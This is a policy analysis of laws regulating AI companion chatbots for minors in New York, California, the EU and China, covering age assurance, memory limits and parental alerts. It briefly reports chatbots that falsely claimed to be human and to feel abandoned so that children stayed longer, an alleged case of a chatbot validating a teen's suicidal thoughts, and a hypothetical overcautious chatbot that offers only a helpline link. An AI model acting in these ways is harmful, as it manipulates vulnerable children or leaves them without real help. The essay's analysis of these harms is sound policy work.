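A survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month (cited in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

Children under 13 also use AI companions, although most of these services set a minimum age of 13. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds in June 2026. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 16% regularly used AI companions. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used any kind of generative AI, 14% confided in it.

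Among the young people surveyed, 59% of AI companion users said they spent more time on these tools than they would like, compared with 45% of general-purpose chatbot users. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of everyone surveyed. Galissaire warns that neither result proves harm, because wanting to cut down isn't the same as addiction, and unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out AI companions.

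Developmental research gives a more specific reason for concern. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. On average, cognitive abilities reached adult levels at about 16, but traits such as impulse control didn't until after 18. In *Peer Influence on Risk Taking, Risk Preference, and Risky Decision Making in Adolescence and Adulthood* (2005), Gardner and Steinberg had people play a driving game either alone or with two peers present. Having peers present increased risk-taking much more in teenagers than in adults.

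Neither study involved chatbots, so applying them here takes some guesswork. They suggest that a 16-year-old could explain exactly why an app says "I'll be lonely without you" and still find it hard to close the app. But maturity arrives gradually, and a rule that suits a 10-year-old may be insulting to a 17-year-old, so the studies don't show that 18 is the right cutoff.

Lawmakers have also responded to particular cases. *SB 1119* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists reports from parents that 42 state attorneys general sent to AI companies in December 2025. In some reports, a chatbot told a child that it was a real person and felt abandoned, to get the child to stay longer. The committee also describes a lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated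 his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. These reports and allegations can't show how common such conversations are.

Chatbots also help some young people. Most of the users in the American survey by McBain and colleagues found the chatbots' advice at least somewhat helpful. Most of the new laws therefore let children keep using chatbots but try to stop the chatbots from acting like friends.

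### New York and California

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), S9051B, bars companies from offering 12 features to users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The word "companion" in its title is misleading, because the law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots, research and technical tools that can't discuss anything else, and systems a business uses internally.

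When a user is known to be a minor, California's SB 243 of 2025 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and avoid sexually explicit material. SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, adds a risk assessment and an independent audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the final text.

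| | New York, S9051B | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
| Basic duty | Don't provide the listed features | Take reasonable measures to prevent the listed conduct |
| Feelings and relationships | No suggestion that the chatbot is human, feels human emotions or has a relationship with the user | No claim to emotions or consciousness, no romance, no claim to understand the child through a special bond |
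| Opinions and appeals | No personal opinions or emotional appeals | No general rule |
| Praise | No flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise that is out of proportion |
| Questions about feelings | None that go beyond a direct response to the user | No specific rule, but no encouraging reliance for emotional support |
| Memory | No use of personal or health information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours old | Off by default, except for safety and some settings |
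| Leaving | No specific rule | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child must return often |
| Time | No limit | By default, one hour per session and two hours per day |
| Outside checks | None required | Independent audit by 2029, then every two years |
| Highest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

Both laws would probably stop a chatbot from telling a child "I'll be lonely without you". A plea that expresses no feelings, such as "Can't we talk a bit longer?", fits California's rule against discouraging breaks better than it fits New York's law. New York's list mentions engagement only where pursuing it overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so a regulator there would have to argue that the plea was an emotional appeal.

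New York's list leaves several important words undefined. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that this raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The final list no longer mentions first-person pronouns, one of the oddities that business groups had complained about.

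California's wording is more lenient. A company that took reasonable measures could defend itself after an occasional lapse, which makes sense because a model generates new text each time. But outsiders then have to judge whether the measures were reasonable, and the law weakens the audits that would help them do so. The June draft required annual audits, with full reports sent to the attorney general. The final version requires an audit every two years, with only a summary sent, although the attorney general can request the full report with good cause. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, a delay that probably covers most apps that offer only companionship.

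SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards minors. The bill gives no date for the deletion, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, the default for new California laws. Most of the replacements start on 1 July 2027, so for six months California will apparently have few chatbot rules specific to minors. The requirement to have a protocol for suicidal users of any age stays in force.

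### Other states, Europe and China

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Most of the laws require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from using techniques that maximise minors' engagement, such as points and rewards, and from discouraging minors from asking adults for help. Washington's law also covers chatbots that simulate loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to stop. Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer minors a chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This could be a very strict test, because a language model can say almost anything.

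The EU's proposed KIDS Act would regulate design more than particular sentences. Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message seems harmless, but months of them could teach the child to turn to the app before anyone else. The European test is meant to address this pattern, while a list like New York's can address the individual messages.

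Providers would have to predict which designs cause dependence before releasing them, which is difficult. Roeingh asks how they could tell dependence apart from ordinary attachment, and notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training. This omission is significant because a chatbot can learn to plead with lonely users from their approval alone. The proposal also restricts promotion of these systems. A social network or game could not automatically switch on a built-in chatbot, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

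EU institutions disagree about when minors should have access to AI companions. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would bar children under 15 from opening accounts on their own on certain social networks and video platforms. It would not apply this limit to AI companions, but children under 13 could use them only if a parent enabled and controlled access. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* calls for a minimum age of 16, or 13 with parental consent, for companions as well as social media.

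Galissaire asks what evidence justifies treating AI companions more leniently than social media. One practical reason is that Article 14 treats companions and general chatbots alike, so an age limit would also stop a 12-year-old from using a chatbot for homework. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting an age limit only for products sold as friends or partners, but users can also come to treat a general chatbot as a friend.

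China's rules on AI companions ban virtual intimate relationships for minors. This ban is easier to apply than a test of dependence, because a regulator can recognise a simulated boyfriend without measuring a user's attachment to it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a character that acts as a devoted best friend.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The proposed *GUARD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) addresses age verification, and the *SAFE KIDS Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require safe design, parental settings and independent audits. Whitford (2026) reports on a House bill that would make developers regularly assess whether their products foster emotional dependence in minors. These assessments would give regulators some of the evidence needed for a ban on "dependence".

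### A bullied 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old in New York tells a chatbot one evening about a humiliating photo of them that classmates passed around. The next day, the teenager opens a new conversation and writes, "I don't want to go to school tomorrow." Courts have not yet interpreted New York's law, so the judgments below are based on its wording.

| Possible reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
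| "Did something happen at school?" | Allowed | It responds to the message and asks about events |
| "If someone is treating you badly, a teacher or parent can help. Do you want to plan what to say to them?" | Allowed | It gives practical help and points to adults |
| "That sounds hard. Are you scared of someone?" | Unclear | The user named no emotion, so the question may go beyond a direct response |
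| "I'm sorry you're having such a bad time." | Unclear | It is ordinary politeness, but may suggest that the chatbot feels sorrow |
| "It was brave of you to bring this up." | Unclear | It could be fair encouragement or flattery |
| "Is this about the photo you mentioned yesterday?" | Barred | It uses personal information from an earlier session |
| "I'd hate to go there too." | Barred | It claims a human emotion |
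| "You can always come to me. I'm your friend." | Barred | It claims a personal relationship |

If the teenager tells the story again today, the chatbot may discuss it in detail, but small differences in wording still matter. "It wasn't your fault" seems to be allowed, but "I don't think it was your fault" is, read literally, a personal opinion. Few people would say the second is more dangerous.

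An inspector can't always tell from a reply's wording whether it is legal, and would also need to see what information the model received. The reply about someone treating the user badly is a sensible guess from today's message, but the same words would break the rule if the system suggested them because it still had yesterday's conversation in memory.

California's law allows more of these replies. It expressly lets chatbots give children age-appropriate information about bullying and does not prohibit asking a worried teenager how they feel. Telling a child "You can always come to me" would still be risky, because it may encourage the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

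New York's list still allows useful help, and most users may not lose much from what it removes. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth brought adults no lasting gain in mental health. The worst effect may come from the overcaution that supporters of light regulation predict. For example, a chatbot could avoid action by the attorney general by sending a teenager who dreads school only a link to a helpline, which would help the teenager little.

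### What forgetting can hide

Roeingh finds two purposes for memory limits in the KIDS Act's explanatory text: to stop companies from building up sensitive information about a child, and to stop chatbots from reinforcing harmful patterns over time. A chatbot that remembers a child's quarrel, favourite song and recurring fear can also seem to know the child in a way that one starting afresh doesn't.

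Memory made little difference to how close participants felt to the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial or in Google DeepMind's, which weakens the case for limiting memory to prevent attachment. However, DeepMind's participants were more open with a chatbot that remembered them, which supports limiting memory to protect privacy. Both trials were short and involved adults, so a year of shared history might matter more to a 13-year-old.

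The harm from a chatbot forgetting past conversations is clearer when a crisis develops over several days. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and talks to the same chatbot the next day. If the child writes only "I'm so tired of everything", a system with no memory will probably treat it as an ordinary complaint.

An example with invented numbers shows how much information a chatbot can lose when it keeps no memory from one day to the next. Suppose that one in every 1,000 teenage users is in serious danger, and that a vaguely hopeless remark is five times as common among those users as among the rest. After one such remark, the chance that the user is in danger is about 0.5%. If the remarks are independent, each further one multiplies the odds by five, so after one remark a day for three days the chance is about 11% (125 ÷ 1,124). A chatbot without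 memory of the earlier days would estimate the risk at 0.5% each day and might never ask whether the user is safe.

California's definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety." The KIDS Act would also allow a chatbot to reuse earlier information where safety requires it. New York's law has no such exception. Read literally, it would stop ChatGPT from using its temporary safety summaries with a teenager in New York, since these are notes about a user's mental health from earlier conversations.

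New York's restriction applies to what a system does during an interaction with the user, so a company might still lawfully have a human reviewer follow up on an earlier conversation outside the chat. It would be safer for the chatbot to act during the original conversation by asking about immediate danger, connecting the user to a crisis line and helping them tell an adult. These steps don't require the chatbot to remember the conversation afterward, but they won't catch a danger that becomes visible only after several days.

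An exception for safety needs the same limits as safety records for adults, or a company could keep a child's whole diary and call it a safety record. A temporary note containing only "possible risk of self-harm, 3 March" would make the chatbot quicker to ask about safety, but would not enable it to say, "I remember how upset you were about the photo."

Such an exception is harder to justify for bullying than for suicide. Bullying can lead to serious harm, but if every painful event counted as a safety matter, the limit on memory would restrict very little. One possible compromise is to let the teenager decide, perhaps with a button that carries a single conversation into the next day. California already lets users aged 16 and over continue a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them, though the 15-year-old in the example would be slightly too young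 to qualify.

### Finding out who is a child

A company can't apply special rules to minors unless it can recognise them. Age assurance means any method of estimating or verifying whether a user is a minor. The simplest is to ask for a date of birth, but children can easily enter a false one. A company can also check an identity document, estimate age from a photo of the user's face, or guess it from activity on the account.

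New York accepts a user's word about their age only when the user says they are a minor. It requires companies to offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that either doesn't rely on a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Unless another law requires otherwise, a company must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterward and may not use it for anything else.

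In California, age checks start with an age bracket that the device's operating system or the app store sends to the app, so the chatbot company doesn't need to see a user's ID or face. The bracket may be wrong if a child set up the device with a false age or is using a parent's device.

Age estimates from faces are also imprecise. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that the best software misjudged ages in visa photos by about three years on average. An error that size makes it hard to tell 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds, though it doesn't matter for a 40-year-old.

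Even a fairly accurate age check can misclassify many adults. Suppose an app has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and its check gets 10% of each group wrong. It would let 10,000 minors into the adult version and put 90,000 adults in the minors' version, where they would make up half of the users. A stricter check would let fewer minors through but misplace more adults, who would have to prove their age with a document or accept the restrictions.

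In New York, the restrictions apply to everyone whose age the company hasn't determined. An adult who declines an age check gets a chatbot that can't offer a personal opinion or remember last week's hospital appointment. California lets a company skip the age check if it treats everyone as a child. Adults using such a chatbot face the two-hour daily limit until the company knows their age. Someone who uses a chatbot to talk about an abusive partner or their sexuality may have a good reason to stay anonymous.

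Age checks can put users' privacy at risk. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed images of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Requiring companies to delete the information immediately would reduce this risk, but users have no way to check that they have done so.

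A better system would separate the age check from the chatbot. A trusted body could check a person's identity document once and give them a digital token that confirms only that they are over 18. The chatbot company would learn the user's age group but not their name, and the trusted body would not learn which app they had opened. A minor could still get around the check by borrowing an adult's phone. The European Parliament supports the Commission's work on an age verification app and wants age checks to be accurate and preserve minors' privacy. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* also calls for "privacy-preserving age assurance".

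American courts may object to the effect of age checks on adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. But states may keep that kind of sexual material from minors, whereas most of what a chatbot says about a bad day is legal for anyone to read. A state that requires age checks for ordinary conversation may therefore find its law harder to defend.

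### Parents and a teenager's own privacy

Parents underestimate how much their children use AI. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of the parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use. Galissaire concludes that the companies should bear the main responsibility.

SB 1119 partly accounts for this through its default settings. Memory and push notifications are initially off, and the time limits are on. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents can also block access for children under 16. A child whose parents never open the settings therefore keeps the strictest protection. But a responsible 17-year-old with uninterested parents can't relax the limits.

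Alerts about self-harm are more difficult because they reveal something the teenager may have told nobody else. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text of SB 1119 is more flexible. If a company decides there is a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may not choose to notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it notifies the parent. If the company knows that a child has seriously hurt themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

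This flexibility is sensible. Most parents would want to know if their child was in danger, and many could help. But a teenager who is afraid of a violent father, or who hasn't told the family that they are gay, may stop confiding in chatbots if they expect a parent to read the conversation, and the chatbot would then have no warning signs to detect. An alert could reduce this risk by telling parents that their child may be in danger and how to help, without quoting what the child wrote.

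Everyday monitoring is harder to justify. According to the committee's analysis, Meta's parental controls include summaries of a child's chats, while OpenAI notifies parents when its system detects acute distress. A parent of a 10-year-old might reasonably want the summaries, but they could be a serious intrusion for a 16-year-old who has asked an embarrassing question about their body. At that age, notifications limited to emergencies would be a better default.

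A bill in Congress also sets different rules by age. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* explains that children under 13 would need a family account, while for teenagers the provider would have to notify a parent. Neither this bill nor SB 1119 lets a teenager choose another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive an alert. That option would be useful for a teenager whose problem is at home.

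### Character.AI removes open-ended chat

Character.AI, which faced several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, went further than these laws require. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their time in these conversations, initially to two hours a day. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

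Barring minors from conversations with AI characters avoids most of the difficulties in New York's list, because nobody has to decide whether a compliment is flattery. It also prevents a character from pleading with a teenager at bedtime, whether developers wrote the plea or the model learned it. The protection depends entirely on the age check, since a 15-year-old who passes as an adult gets the full adult product.

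The ban also stopped teenagers from using the characters harmlessly, for example to write fiction or practise a language. Some had probably become attached to a character, and less than a month was a short time to get used to losing it. China's persona closures caused grief even among adults. A company that removes a companion from children could ease the loss by letting them save their stories and by pointing them to people they can talk to.

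Other companies still let teenagers talk to their chatbots but have added controls. Snap lets parents restrict its My AI chatbot, Google has stricter content rules for teenagers who use Gemini, and xAI's Kids Mode blocks mature topics and requires a PIN to turn off. Such a filter can remove sexual content but may not stop a chatbot from telling a child that it misses them.

### Whether the measures work

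New York's law and the main duties in SB 1119 are not yet in force, so no one can have measured their effects. Similar measures in other industries give some idea of what to expect.

The results for time limits are discouraging. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no sign that heavy play had declined. Their data didn't show players' ages, so a fall among children could have gone unnoticed, and China has since tightened the rule. California's two-hour daily limit has another weakness. It applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches the limit with one company's can switch to another's.

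Age checks can also push people toward services that don't comply. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) examined American states that required age checks for pornography. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for a large noncompliant site rose by 48% and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The study couldn't separate children from adults. If chatbot users behave the same way, a strict law could move some teenagers from a large company with a crisis protocol to a small foreign app without one.

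Few families may use parental controls that they have to set up themselves. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told US senators that about 400,000 of its roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to its parental tools. Such low use is a good argument for strong default settings like California's, which protect children even if their parents do nothing.

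Restricting relationship-like behaviour has the best experimental support, but that support comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial with adults. If teenagers respond similarly, the restriction should reduce attachment in at least some of them. Reminders that the chatbot is an AI have less support, since adults can become dependent on companions they know are software.

The new laws start at different times, so researchers will be able to test their effects better. They could survey the same teenagers in New York, California and a state with no such law before January 2027, and again that spring and autumn. If late-night chatbot use fell in New York in the spring but in California only after July, the laws would be a likely cause. The surveys would also have to ask about sleep, time with friends and whether teenagers had told an adult about a serious problem, because a fall in chatbot use would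 be a poor result if a bullied 15-year-old had simply stopped telling anyone.
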